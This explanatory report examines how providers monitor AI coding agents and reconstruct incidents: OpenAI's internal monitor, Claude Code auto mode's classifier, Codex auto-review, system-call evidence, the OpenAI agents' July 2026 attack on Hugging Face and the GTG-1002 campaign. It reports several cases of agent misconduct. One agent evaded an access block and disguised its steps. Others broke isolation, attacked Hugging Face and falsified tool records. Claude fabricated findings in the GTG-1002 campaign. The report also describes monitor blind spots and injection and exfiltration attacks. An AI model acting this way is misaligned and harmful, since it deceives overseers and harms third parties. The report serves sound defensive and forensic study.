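In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents its employees use. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the monitor uses GPT-5.4 Thinking and reads the full conversation: the instructions, the messages, the model's reasoning, the tool calls and the tool outputs. The monitor reviews each interaction within 30 minutes after it ends and passes suspicious cases to people.

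The system had run for five months and covered tens of millions of trajectories (complete records of an agent's work on a task). About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them from OpenAI's deliberate tests. No real conversation reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for serious cases such as coherent scheming.

If "tens of millions" means 20 million, the monitor raised a moderate alert in one of every 20,000 trajectories, which is few enough for people to review. The alert rate doesn't measure how many cases the monitor missed, and OpenAI says it can't yet measure that confidently for real traffic. The monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported independently, but this comparison leaves out any cases the employees didn't notice.

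In one case, an agent got an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around the restriction. It also disguised some of its actions and split the work into steps that looked less suspicious individually. A monitor with access to the whole session is much more likely to detect this than one that evaluates each step separately.

The monitor covered more than 99.9% of the traffic. That figure is a share of traffic, so a session counts as monitored even if a program on the machine did something it never printed. The monitor presumably also receives long outputs in the same shortened form as the agent.

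Internal use is a favourable case for several reasons:

- OpenAI is both the provider and the customer, so no outside customer's contract stops it from keeping the requests.
- It can standardize the setup. The uncovered traffic, less than 0.1%, came mainly from custom or local setups, which are normal among outside customers.
- Its investigators can ask the employee what happened and may be able to examine the machine.
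- Most employees have no reason to deceive the monitor, whereas a provider looking for misuse by outsiders has to expect some who do.

OpenAI has access to the model's reasoning for outside customers too, so that is not one of these advantages. The internal results show that a provider can monitor nearly all of a large volume of coding sessions, but they are much weaker evidence of how well the same monitor would work with a customer's incomplete records.

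### A check that leaves out tool results on purpose

In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier, rather than the user, approves or blocks actions. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier reads only the user's messages and the model's tool calls. Anthropic removes from the classifier's input all tool results, however short, and the text that Claude writes.

The classifier doesn't receive Claude's text, so that Claude's arguments can't lead it to a bad decision. Tool results can contain hostile instructions from a web page or file, so a separate check scans them before Claude reads them. According to Anthropic, the classifier seldom needs these results. If Claude tries to send a file of passwords to an outside address that the user never mentioned, the classifier can block the attempt without information about what prompted it.

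The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter flags anything that might be dangerous, then a slower stage reasons about the flagged actions and allows most of them. Anthropic tested it on ordinary actions from its employees' sessions, real cases where Claude did more than the user had allowed, and artificial attempts to send data to outsiders.

| | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked (10,000 tested) | Real overreach missed (52 tested) | Artificial data leaks missed (1,000 tested) |
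|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The 17% comes from so few cases that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. A false alarm during a session does little harm, because Claude gets the reason for the block and usually finds another way. After a session, a false alarm takes up a reviewer's time, and a rate of 0.4% would mean 80,000 false alarms in 20 million trajectories, even if the monitor made only one decision per trajectory.

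Missing tool results don't seem to explain most of the classifier's misses. In most of those Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, one user had asked Claude to "clean up the PR", which doesn't clearly permit overwriting the project's history.

Anthropic also tried giving the classifier the tool results and Claude's own text, but the classifier then did worse on the cases of overreach. Anthropic suspects that a shorter transcript is easier to read and leaves less room for Claude's framing. Anthropic reports only the combined effect of the two additions, so the tool results alone might have been harmless or even useful. Pramod and colleagues cite a study by Arike and colleagues (2026) in which monitors often did better with less text.

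A version that read only tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions users had plainly asked for. This kind of check therefore requires the user's messages but not tool results. Truncation removes tool results, while compaction can remove the user's messages from later requests. Compaction is probably the greater danger for a monitor that judges whether an action was authorized, unless the monitor gets those messages elsewhere. *Governance Decay* (2026) also found that compaction can delete safety constraints from an agent's context, separately from any effect of the context's length.

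Leaving out tool results also hides where Claude got its information. If Claude tries to cancel job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier can't determine whether Claude found it in a query result or made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation in return for better protection against hostile instructions.

Later changes suggest that a little of the right information can help more than full outputs. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic then improved the classifier, mainly by giving it facts about the environment, such as whether a repository is public. The classifier's miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

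That figure includes attacks that Apollo had shared with Anthropic. On a separate set that Anthropic never had, the new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

The classifier now also gets the current state of the repository before Claude runs a command such as `git reset --hard`, which discards uncommitted changes. It can't tell from the command, or even from a 400,000-character build log, whether the reset would destroy a week's work or nothing, but a few lines of status information are enough.

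Missing context can make the classifier too lenient or too strict. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warned that the classifier might allow risky actions if Claude didn't know enough about the user's environment. The classifier can also block routine work when it doesn't recognize a company's own servers, so Anthropic lets organizations list the repositories, storage and domains they trust.

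Even with these gaps, the classifier compares well with a tired user. In an experiment that Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers each got one clearly dangerous command among their normal permission prompts. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them.

Auto mode doesn't check everything, though. In the version Anthropic first described, file reads, searches and edits inside the project skipped the classifier. The classifier checks for risky actions, so it can't replace a monitor that looks for patterns across a session.

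By November 2026, Anthropic's servers could run this check as part of the session's normal model requests. Anthropic's *Permission modes* says that if a hook changes an action after the server has reviewed it, Claude Code can refuse to run the changed action. For actions the server reviews, this reduces one of the losses in the table, because the command that runs is less likely to differ from the one the server approved.

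### A reviewer that does read tool results

OpenAI made the opposite choice for Codex. *Auto-review* describes a second agent that decides whether Codex may act outside its sandbox. This reviewer gets a shortened transcript that typically includes relevant tool outputs, but not the model's hidden reasoning. It can also run read-only checks for missing context, but rarely does.

This ability could make up for some truncation. A reviewer working during the session might open a saved log or check what a folder contains before approving its deletion, which a provider reviewing the requests the next day can't do.

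*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's reviewer blocked 90.3% of artificial cases of overreach and approved 99.1% of real requests from OpenAI's employees. Its miss rate of 9.7% is lower than auto mode's 17%, but Anthropic tested auto mode on real cases and the two systems use different models, so we can't tell from this comparison whether reading tool results helps.

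Auto-review covers only a small part of what the agent does. In an illustrative set of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and never reached the reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model with hidden aims could act inside the sandbox without the reviewer seeing it, and they recommend using other kinds of monitoring alongside auto-review.

### What operating-system evidence adds

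A provider's own records are least useful for measuring the losses at the top of the table, where a program prints nothing about what it did. In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured these losses by recording the same sessions in two ways.

Claude Code ran with Claude Haiku 4.5 in 4,047 sessions, each in its own container, an isolated environment for running programs. One record of the sessions contained the tool descriptions, the user's prompt and the full transcript, which is close to what a provider receives. The other contained system calls, the requests programs make to the operating system's kernel when they open a file, start another program or contact a server. Sessions averaged about 3,500 recorded events.

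A planted attack succeeded in roughly a third of the sessions. These attacks came from tampered tools, hostile text in files or web pages, or the user's own prompt. The study tested ten detectors, from simple statistical models to language models, on each record separately and on both together.

Adding system calls to the transcript improved all ten detectors, even on families of attacks that weren't in the training data. On those attacks, seven detectors did best with both records, and the other three did best with system calls alone. The highest score, an AUC of 0.922, came from a small language model that used only system calls.

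The gain depended heavily on the type of attack. This table gives the ten detectors' average AUC after training on similar attacks.

| Attack | Transcript | System calls | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent exfiltration via logging | 0.586 | 0.976 | 0.970 |
| Audit-log poisoning | 0.608 | 0.932 | 0.954 |
| Preference manipulation | 0.687 | 0.701 | 0.834 |
| Retrieval reference injection | 0.906 | 0.703 | 0.927 |
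| Output directive write | 0.967 | 0.962 | 0.970 |

In silent exfiltration, a tool reads credentials and writes them to a log, and neither step appears in the transcript. The detectors did little better than chance when they read the transcript, but almost always recognized the attack when they read the system calls. The result for audit logs is less certain, because only 11 sessions contained that attack.

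For retrieval reference injection, by contrast, the transcript is the better record, because the attack manipulates text and leaves no distinctive trace in the system calls. For the last attack in the table, either record is enough, and combining them gains almost nothing. King and colleagues list three classes of attack that escape both records, including attacks that only change the content of a tool's answer.

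The study measures how much monitoring suffers because programs never print some text. It doesn't measure the effect of truncation, because it didn't compare long outputs with shortened ones. It may also make transcripts seem less useful than they are, because four of the ten detectors read only numerical features, such as counts of tool calls, and couldn't use the meaning of the text.

System calls aren't easy to interpret either. A standard set of security rules for servers scored only 0.565 to 0.572, because ordinary coding agents also start programs, search through files and contact servers. One of the trained detectors had an AUC of only 0.662 when the researchers moved it to a different agent. It had come to rely on the number of temporary files, which Claude Code always creates and the other agent often doesn't.

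Real attacks are also far rarer than in this test. Suppose, using invented rates, that a detector catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 5% of harmless sessions, and that one session in 10,000 contains an attack. Among a million sessions, it would find 90 of the 100 attacks and raise about 50,000 false alarms. With that many false alarms, a provider couldn't simply send every flagged session to a person.

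A provider would also have to obtain the system calls. King and colleagues could assign every event to a session because each agent had its own container. Their method doesn't cover agents built into a code editor or desktop application, though many developers use agents this way.

### No direct test of truncation

No published experiment appears to have run the same monitor on full and truncated outputs from the same sessions, so the effect of truncation on monitoring has to be inferred from related results. *StopLoss*, for instance, gave every monitor the same shortened text, which makes the comparison between monitors fair but can't show what the missing text would have added.

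*Harness or Model?* (2026) comes closest to answering this, although it tested coding agents, not monitors. It compared limits of 100,000 and 30,000 bytes per tool output on 12 tasks. The result was inconclusive because the saved records contained only about the first 2,000 characters of each output, so nobody could tell whether any output had been long enough to be cut at the lower limit.

A useful test would have to save the full outputs, record where the client cut them, and include cases where the only sign of harm is in the missing part. It should also score intent, actions and outcome separately, because a single average could hide a large loss on outcome behind good results on the other two.

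## How well can a session be reconstructed from the provider's record?

To reconstruct a session, an investigator must establish what happened, in what order, and how strong the evidence is for each event. Two published investigations show how much of this an investigator can learn from a provider's own records. In the first, OpenAI's agents attacked another company from OpenAI's infrastructure, so OpenAI could examine the machines the agents ran on. In the second, attackers used Claude Code on machines that Anthropic couldn't examine.

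### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents try to break into software through a specified flaw. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but roughly 1,200 found a way to exchange messages through a shared package repository, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

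In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what the agents did and why. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits.

The two main sources were a copy of the agents' message board and a set of about 1,300 transcripts. The copy had about 1.2 million entries, which made up just over 70,000 messages and files because the agents had split each file into hundreds or thousands of entries. Each transcript contained the actions and readable reasoning from one agent's run.

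OpenAI had much better access here than a provider has to a session on a user's machine. It ran the agents' containers and the repository that carried their messages, so it could copy the board directly. If the agents had run on customers' machines, OpenAI might still have had the transcripts but would have had no separate copy of the board to check them against.

### How complete were the transcripts?

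The investigators used the board to measure what the transcripts were missing. They picked 100 messages at random and had an AI agent search for the tool call that wrote each one. It found the call for 93 messages, found only the likely author for six, and couldn't trace the last one.

They concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, but that the transcripts captured only a bit over 90% of it. With a sample of 100, the captured share could plausibly be from about 86% to 97%.

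The gaps had several unrelated causes:

| What was missing | Cause |
|---|---|
| About 70% of the relevant activity, during the first two visits | OpenAI had selected the transcripts by keyword |
| An estimated 3–4% of the agents' activity after they found the board | Container resets |
| The ends of some transcripts | Unknown |
| Some messages between agents | The agents also used channels outside the copied part of the repository |
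| Messages from before July 6 | OpenAI had replaced the repository after an earlier security problem |
| The times of individual actions | OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct them within the available time and computing power |
| Events before June 26 or after July 13 | The agreed scope of the investigation |

The largest gap arose because the first set of transcripts was incomplete, not because data had been lost. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators sampled 100 messages at that stage. Fifteen concerned Hugging Face, and the investigators could find the author of only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test on about 300 such messages and estimated that those transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

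The rest was still in OpenAI's records. For the third visit, OpenAI searched for transcripts that mentioned the board's location and found 1,196, some of which the investigators already had. The investigators discovered only with this fuller set that agents had falsified some tool records, in small tests that affected roughly 7% of the transcripts.

A container reset returned an agent's container and memory to an earlier state and erased its activity since then from its transcript. Messages it had already posted stayed on the board, so after one reset an agent found messages of its own that it didn't remember sending. Compaction can also make a model lose track of its earlier work, but it leaves the provider's earlier records intact.

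Three of the sampled messages were dated 30 minutes, two hours and three and a half hours after the end of their author's transcript. Wijk and colleagues call this truncation, meaning that a transcript ends too early, not that a client shortened a tool result.

They don't attribute any of the gaps to shortened outputs or to compaction. But their test couldn't have detected shortened outputs, because it only checked whether the action that wrote a message was present. A transcript could contain every tool call and still lack the middle of every long output.

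Compaction probably did little to hinder reconstruction in this case. The investigators searched every context window in the dataset, which suggests the transcripts included text from before each agent's last window.

OpenAI switched to a fresh repository on July 6, after agents had gained administrator access to the old one. This was a reasonable security measure, but it erased everything on the old board. OpenAI copied the new board on July 20, after agents had regained administrator access. The investigators saw agents try to change or delete messages but didn't see them succeed, and they couldn't rule out that some messages had been changed or deleted before the copy was made.

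### Reconstructing the times

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run, but no times for the actions in between. To estimate them, the investigators looked for moments when an agent learned the real time, for instance by running the `date` command or receiving a dated response from a web server. They assumed that the actions between two such moments were evenly spaced.

Suppose step 100 happened at 10:00 and step 160 at 10:30. The method would place step 120 at 10:10. But if step 101 was a build that took 25 minutes and the other steps took about five seconds each, step 120 happened just before 10:27.

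To check the method, they hid known times one at a time and estimated each from its neighbours. Over about 139,000 tests, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. The largest error was about nine hours.

The test makes the method look better than it is, because known times tend to cluster. If an agent runs `date` five times in ten minutes, each hidden time has close neighbours, while a two-hour stretch without any known time contributes nothing to the test. OpenAI also retrieved the exact times of 20 actions as a check. The known times were accurate to within seconds and the estimated ones to within minutes. The investigators still expect errors of hours in some stretches with few known times and near the beginnings and ends of transcripts.

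A provider that records when each request arrives doesn't have this problem. Even without times, the conversation history preserves the order of events within one session. An investigator needs clock times to compare several sessions or match a session to another company's logs. In this case, one falsified record seemed to date from before the board existed, and the investigators suspect their estimated time was wrong.

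### Errors by the AI analysts

The transcripts were often many millions of tokens long, so the three investigators couldn't read them in six days. They gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which cost roughly $400,000 in API credits, or about $300 per transcript. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators could only spot-check.

The investigators caught some serious errors. One agent overlooked a large amount of data when preparing a figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described how an attacking agent had submitted malicious code under a harmless-looking title, but didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked another agent to review that case, it said the earlier account might have exaggerated how concerning the behaviour was.

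About 5% of the attacking agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, so the investigators were relying on a model that had taken part in the attack. They noticed no lies in its analysis but aren't confident they would have caught them. They expect that a human with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but the investigators could not have finished in six days without AI help.

The amount of text caused these errors, and a more complete record would have given the analysts even more to misread. Even with all the data, the investigators don't know why a large share of the agents stopped at about 01:30 on July 12. They also relied on timelines that Hugging Face and OpenAI had compiled for some technical details of what happened inside Hugging Face's systems.

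### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

Anthropic had a narrower view of an attack it discovered in mid-September 2025. Its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group the company calls GTG-1002 used Claude Code to break into computer networks. The operators had built a framework that divided each attack into small tasks and gave them to separate instances of Claude. Each task looked legitimate on its own, and the operators claimed to work for security firms testing defences.

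Over ten days, Anthropic mapped the operation and banned accounts as it identified them. It counted roughly 30 targets and traced the attacks from the first network scans to the data theft. Claude had also written detailed notes on the services and passwords it found. These notes let the operators resume an attack after a break, and they probably helped the investigators too.

But those notes weren't always true. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made up data. It reported passwords that turned out not to work and presented public information as important discoveries. An investigator who relied on the notes alone would therefore have counted too many break-ins. Anthropic says it validated "a handful of successful intrusions" but doesn't explain how.

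The report's best-known claim is that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work by itself. Anthropic inferred this from the pace and number of requests and from patterns of activity. At its peak, the operation sustained several requests per second, too fast for a person to have written each one. Claude also received much more data from the operators than it returned as text, which suggests that it was analysing stolen material rather than explaining things to a reader.

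This is good evidence of automation but weaker evidence of what percentage of the work Claude did by itself. Anthropic says it can only see how people use Claude. Suppose its record contained 100 tasks, 85 of which Claude did by itself, and the operators did another 50 with other tools. Claude would have done 85% of the recorded tasks by itself, but only 57% of all 150.

The operators did some work outside the sessions. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said people had to build the framework and that this was the hardest part. He estimated the campaign would otherwise have taken a team of about ten.

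Anthropic's record also shows only part of the stolen data. In one example from the report, Claude downloaded the complete results of a database search to the operators' system and then analysed them. Anthropic would have received whatever Claude read during the analysis. Any other data the operators copied might never have appeared in a request.

The record is even weaker for what happened after the break-ins. Anthropic writes that evidence "suggests" the group passed its access on to other teams. If those teams didn't use Claude, Anthropic had no record of what they did.

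Anthropic attributes the campaign to the Chinese state with high confidence. Some of the evidence came from usage logs, which showed that the operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and apparently stopped for a Chinese holiday. Klein's main reasons were similarities to earlier Chinese operations and targets that fitted the interests of China's Ministry of State Security. Anthropic could recognize either only by using knowledge about the group that no session transcript contains. Klein added that he couldn't disclose all the evidence.

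### What the critics found missing

Security researchers complained that outsiders couldn't check the report. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher quoted by CyberScoop, noted that it contained no indicators of compromise. These are traces, such as network addresses or file fingerprints, that other organizations can search for in their own systems. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a consultant with the same objection, and *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* says good incident reports usually include them.

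Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but wanted to know where Claude had failed and how often people had stepped in. She also asked for prompts and code samples. SC Media listed other things the security community normally looks for, including third-party validation and statements from government agencies.

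Anthropic had access to some of this information. Klein said the company had shared indicators privately with technology firms and research labs. The prompts, the generated code and many of the failures should also have been in its record, at least while it kept the requests. Anthropic may have had good reasons not to publish this material, which could help other attackers.

Anthropic couldn't get the victims' confirmation from its own record. A reader of the public report can't easily tell which details Anthropic withheld and which it never had.

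### Correct answers without evidence

An investigator can often guess what is missing from the record, and may well be right. In *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models that read agent logs can distinguish guesses from findings.

Yun and colleagues used 64 cases from saved runs in a simulated bank. In each case, an agent took an action such as transferring money. The agents had been asked to cite the inputs behind their actions, using short labels such as "in-3". A separate table linked each label to a record. The researchers call such a link a binding.

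In one case, the agent read a bill and then sent money to the account number on it, citing "in-3". The log shows that the account number appeared in the bill before the transfer, but without the table, it doesn't show that "in-3" means the bill. Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly named the bill as the cited record both with and without the table, but the evidence supported that answer only with the table.

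Yun and colleagues therefore scored whether the records supported an answer separately from whether the answer was correct. An answer is grounded if it states exactly what the supplied records justify. If the records don't settle the question, the grounded answer is that the evidence is insufficient, which they call a justified abstention. A definite answer that goes beyond the records is an unsupported assertion, even if it is true.

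Two models, Sonnet and GPT-5.6 Luna, read every case with and without the table, and with either the original labels or random ones, for a total of 512 readings. An earlier study of the same size compared other combinations of evidence. The results below are for the 28 cases whose answer depended on the missing links, with the original labels.

| | Sonnet | Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Without the table: justified abstentions | 2 | 7 |
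| Without the table: unsupported assertions | 26 | 21 |
| Unsupported assertions that were correct | 22 | 12 |
| With the table: supported answers | 24 | 21 |
| With the table: unsupported assertions | 4 | 5 |

Sonnet's guesses were right 85% of the time and Luna's 57%, so scoring only correctness would have hidden most of the problem. Over all 64 cases, the table raised Sonnet's number of correct answers from 46 to 49 and its number of grounded answers from 26 to 49.

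Asking a second model didn't solve the problem either, because in 11 cases both models gave the same correct but unsupported answer. Replacing the labels with random ones made Luna more cautious in the 28 cases but had no effect on Sonnet's 26 unsupported assertions.

The agents' own explanations didn't help the models find the relevant records. In the earlier study, Luna found the complete set of records containing the value in 60 of the 64 cases when it had only the tool log, and in 55 when it also had the agent's explanations. Sonnet found the complete set in 64 cases with only the log and 63 with the explanations added. These differences are too small to show that the explanations do harm.

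Even with the table, each model gave 12 to 16 ungrounded answers in 64 cases. A simple program that matched text and looked up labels made no errors and abstained whenever it should have. For questions that can be answered by matching records, such a program is a better tool than a model.

The study covers 13 tasks in one simulated bank, and no human investigators took part. Yun and colleagues removed the links deliberately, so their results don't show how often real records lack them.

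Investigators have had trouble identifying agents in practice. For their first two visits, Wijk and colleagues thought "PHASEONE" on the message board was a stage of a project, when it was the name of an agent. They also quote a passage of reasoning in their report and admit that they lost track of which agent produced it.

In a coding session, an identifier normally links each tool result to its tool call, but a compaction summary has no such links. If the summary includes a claim that the tests passed, an investigator can't tell from the summary which run the claim refers to, or whether the model misread a log.

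### Grading findings from an incomplete record

The same distinction applies to findings from a coding session. Suppose a user asks Claude Code to publish a new version of a program, and a customer's data later appears online. The provider's record shows that the model ran `./release.sh`, a script it had never opened. The script printed a long log and failed at its last step. The client sent only the beginning and end of the log, with the line "Upload complete" near the end. The model then edited `config.ts` to fix the error.

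| Finding | Evidence in the provider's record | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| The model requested `./release.sh` | The call is in the provider's own response | Supported |
| The client ran `./release.sh` | The client returned a result for that call | Supported as the client's account |
| The model received the log | The request contains the two ends | Supported for the two ends, and the model did not receive the middle |
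| The agent changed `config.ts` | The edit call and a result reporting success | Supported for this edit, unresolved for any changes the script made |
| The script sent out customer data | The line "Upload complete" | Unresolved |

The first finding is the strongest because it rests on text from the provider's own model and doesn't depend on the client. For the second, the provider has to trust the client and any hooks the user has installed. If the session had ended before the client sent the result, the investigator could only say that the model had generated a call to run the command.

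The third finding is about what the model received, which is easier to establish than what the script printed. The provider has the same text as the model, so its record could support a finding that the model received no warning about customer data, but not that the script gave no warning, because the warning might have been in the middle of the log.

A later read of `config.ts` could confirm the fourth finding, but it wouldn't reveal any other files that the release script had rewritten.

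The last finding is a guess, because the record doesn't show what the script uploaded or where it went. It is the most tempting guess, since the data leaked, the script uploaded something, and the times may fit. It may be right, as most of Sonnet's guesses were, but an accurate report would say that the script reported an upload whose contents and destination are unknown. If the model had written the upload command itself, with the file and the address in it, the record would support a much stronger finding about what the model was trying to send, though it still wouldn't show that the data arrived.

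All five grades depend on the provider having kept the original requests. If only the summary from a later compaction survives, an investigator can at most report that these events appear in that summary.

Showing that something didn't happen requires more evidence than showing that it did. To show that the model never requested a deletion, the provider needs all of the model's responses, including those to subagents. The provider can't show from its own record that no data left the machine, because programs can send data silently.

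Estimating how complete the record is helps an investigator word a negative finding. Wijk and colleagues searched for agents that had tried to warn a human about the attack and found none, though three to six had considered it. Their transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the activity on the board, so even if the AI analysts missed nothing, a single warning sent at a random moment might have had nearly a 10% chance of falling into a gap. Some of the gaps were at the ends of transcripts, so a warning sent shortly before an agent stopped would have been more likely than most actions to be missing.

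## Which records outside the provider can fill the gaps?

In the release-script example, the provider has the words "Upload complete" but no record of what the script uploaded or where. Other records may contain that information. The client writes a log on the user's machine, the employer may collect usage data, and the service that received the upload probably keeps its own records. A monitoring program may also have recorded what the script did.

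### Local session logs

Claude Code keeps its session files under `~/.claude/projects`. According to Anthropic, they include the conversation and records of requests to the model. They can also contain the standing instructions and tool descriptions, so an investigator with access to the machine can sometimes use them to recover most of what the provider received.

Some of the most useful material is outside the main session file. Anthropic lists separate folders for subagents' conversations, large outputs (`tool-results`), and copies of files from before Claude edited them. The client keeps those copies for the latest 100 checkpoints, plus the first copy of every file, so the original `config.ts` should still be available after even a very long session. An investigator who takes only the main session file will miss it.

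The `tool-results` folder can fill the gap that truncation leaves in the provider's record, at least for successful commands. `release.sh` failed, and Claude Code gives no file path for the output of a failed command, so there may be no complete copy. In that case, the local log has only the beginning and end of the output, just like the provider's record.

Compaction does much less damage to the local log. When a user resumes a compacted session, Claude Code loads only the latest summary and everything after it, but the older messages remain in the file.

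Zhu and colleagues found that Codex also logs how long each tool ran, whereas for Claude Code they had to calculate this from the times of the call and the result. The gap between those times may include a wait for the user's permission, so a long gap doesn't prove that a command ran for long.

### Deleted and altered logs

Claude Code deletes transcripts after 30 days by default. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) called this a "nasty default behavior" and recommended raising the limit to 99,999 days.

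An investigator should look for the transcript file even after 30 days. Anthropic says Claude Code keeps transcripts from its desktop app and from Cowork indefinitely, unless the user or the organization has set a limit. Claude Code also pauses the cleanup when it can't safely determine the retention period, for instance when it can't read a settings file.

The local log may also outlast the provider's copy. In the earlier example, the session ran from March 1 to March 28, and by April 10 the provider had deleted the requests sent before the compaction. If Claude Code measures a transcript's age from the last change to the file, the whole conversation would stay on the user's machine until about April 27.

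Users can also stop Claude Code from writing transcripts, or delete a project's transcripts and file copies with the command `claude purge`. A missing log is therefore weak evidence that someone hid something. The command does not delete the session's scratchpad, a temporary folder for Claude's helper scripts and drafts, but the operating system may clear it when the machine restarts.

The transcripts are unencrypted text, and only the operating system's file permissions protect them. The user can edit them, and so can the agent or any program it starts, unless a sandbox prevents it. Wijk and colleagues found that some of OpenAI's agents had falsified tool records.

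The provider's record offers a partial check on the local files, because tool results that appear in both should match. But it can't check text the provider never received, which is the local text that would add most to the investigation. For example, if the `tool-results` folder contains a 400,000-character log and the provider received only a short preview, someone could rewrite the middle of the log without contradicting the provider's record.

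Logs can mislead even when nobody has tampered with them. If a user opens the same session in two terminals, Claude Code mixes the messages from both in one file, which then reads like a single, disjointed conversation.

Copying logs to another machine makes later tampering harder. Anthropic's *Persist sessions to external storage* describes how developers building agents with its software kit can mirror transcripts to a database or cloud storage. In Claude Code, a hook can archive the transcript when the session ends, but the copy includes any changes made to the transcript during the session.

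### Telemetry that an employer collects

Telemetry is data that a program automatically reports about its own operation. Claude Code can send it to an employer's systems through OpenTelemetry, a widely used standard. Anthropic describes three kinds:

- metrics, such as total tokens and cost;
- a log event for each prompt, request to the model, error and tool result;
- traces, still in beta, which follow each model request, tool call and hook.

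The employer decides how long to keep telemetry, so it may still have this data after the provider and the user's machine have deleted their records.

By default, Claude Code removes the text of prompts from the events it records, according to Panther, a security company whose product collects those events. An organization can turn on one setting to include that text, a second to add details such as tool parameters, and a third to save complete requests and responses to files.

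The third setting gives the employer its own copy of what the provider received. That copy is valuable under a zero-retention contract, but it doesn't restore truncated output. Systems that receive telemetry also tend to limit the size of each record, so a long prompt or tool result may lose more text.

Telemetry may be most useful for checking other records. If the employer's system received 212 tool-result events from a session and the local log contains 209, the log is missing three. One event also records the cleanup of old transcripts, which may help an investigator distinguish routine deletion from a deliberate purge.

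All this depends on the developer using a client that the employer has configured. A developer who installs a different agent or works on a personal computer may produce no telemetry.

### Logs of the services an agent contacted

The storage service that received the upload from `release.sh` may have recorded the account, the time, the sender's network address, and the name and size of each file. Unlike the sender's records, the service's log can show that the data arrived, and normally neither the user nor the agent can edit it.

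Hugging Face, the target of the July 2026 attack, had evidence first and disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI had its agents' transcripts but did not find until July 20 that those agents had probably carried out the attack, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

A service's log is much weaker evidence of why something happened. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases that OpenAI has disclosed since September 2026. In one, an agent had already retrieved the right data, but posted it on a public text-sharing site to get a web address that its browser tool could cite. In the other, a fault kept several agents from reading each other's files, so they passed a spreadsheet through a public file-hosting site, even though they were supposed to use only local files.

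Both cases could look like deliberate leaks in the records of the sites that received the uploads. An investigator could learn the motive only from the agents' transcripts, so they need both sets of records.

Services also tend to attribute actions to accounts. If an agent uses a developer's access key, the log contains the developer's name, and ten agents that share one key may look like one busy user. The investigator has to match times and network addresses to work out which session was responsible, which is harder if the two computers' clocks differ.

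Services keep logs for different lengths of time, often depending on the customer's plan. Asking early reduces the risk that routine deletion will remove the evidence first. A service may also refuse to share its logs without a court order, particularly if the investigator isn't the account holder.

### Recording what programs do on the machine

AgentSpy, a system by Bühler and colleagues, runs the agent in a small virtual machine, an isolated computer simulated in software, and records the network traffic and system calls of the agent and of every program the agent starts. It therefore doesn't depend on the client's record of the session.

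One of their examples shows how little a transcript may contain. An attacker adds an instruction to a skill, a folder of guidance and scripts that an agent can use for a certain kind of task. The instruction tells the agent to run `sync_cache.sh` before reporting its results. The script sends the user's private login keys to an outside server, then performs the check the task requires.

The transcript contains one command, which finished successfully. The system calls include opening the key file `id_rsa` and connecting to `drop.example.net`. The transcript omits these actions because its smallest unit is a single tool call, however much a program does during that call. In a harmless case from the same work, one tool call ran a few lines of code that contacted Crossref, a database of publications, 35 times.

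For `release.sh`, such a recording would list the files the script opened and the hosts it contacted, but it might not show what the script uploaded. AgentSpy doesn't log most operations on files that are already open, to keep its logs manageable, and programs usually encrypt what they send. The investigator would still need the storage service's log to learn which files arrived.

Bühler and colleagues first tested whether these recordings can distinguish one kind of work from another. They ran 77 tasks three times with each of three models, all using Codex, and reduced each run to the commands it executed, the files it read or wrote and the hosts it contacted. They then compared how each run's activity was distributed. For one type of resource, such as hosts, the similarity of runs *a* and *b* is

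sim(*a*, *b*) = Σ min(*p*ₐ, *p*_b) / Σ max(*p*ₐ, *p*_b)

where *p*ₐ and *p*_b are the shares of each run's activity that involved a given host. Suppose one run contacts Crossref ten times and a second database twice, so the shares are 5/6 and 1/6. Another run contacts each of them six times, so both shares are 1/2. The smaller shares add up to 2/3 and the larger ones to 4/3, which gives a similarity of 0.5. Identical shares give 1, even if one run made twice as many contacts.

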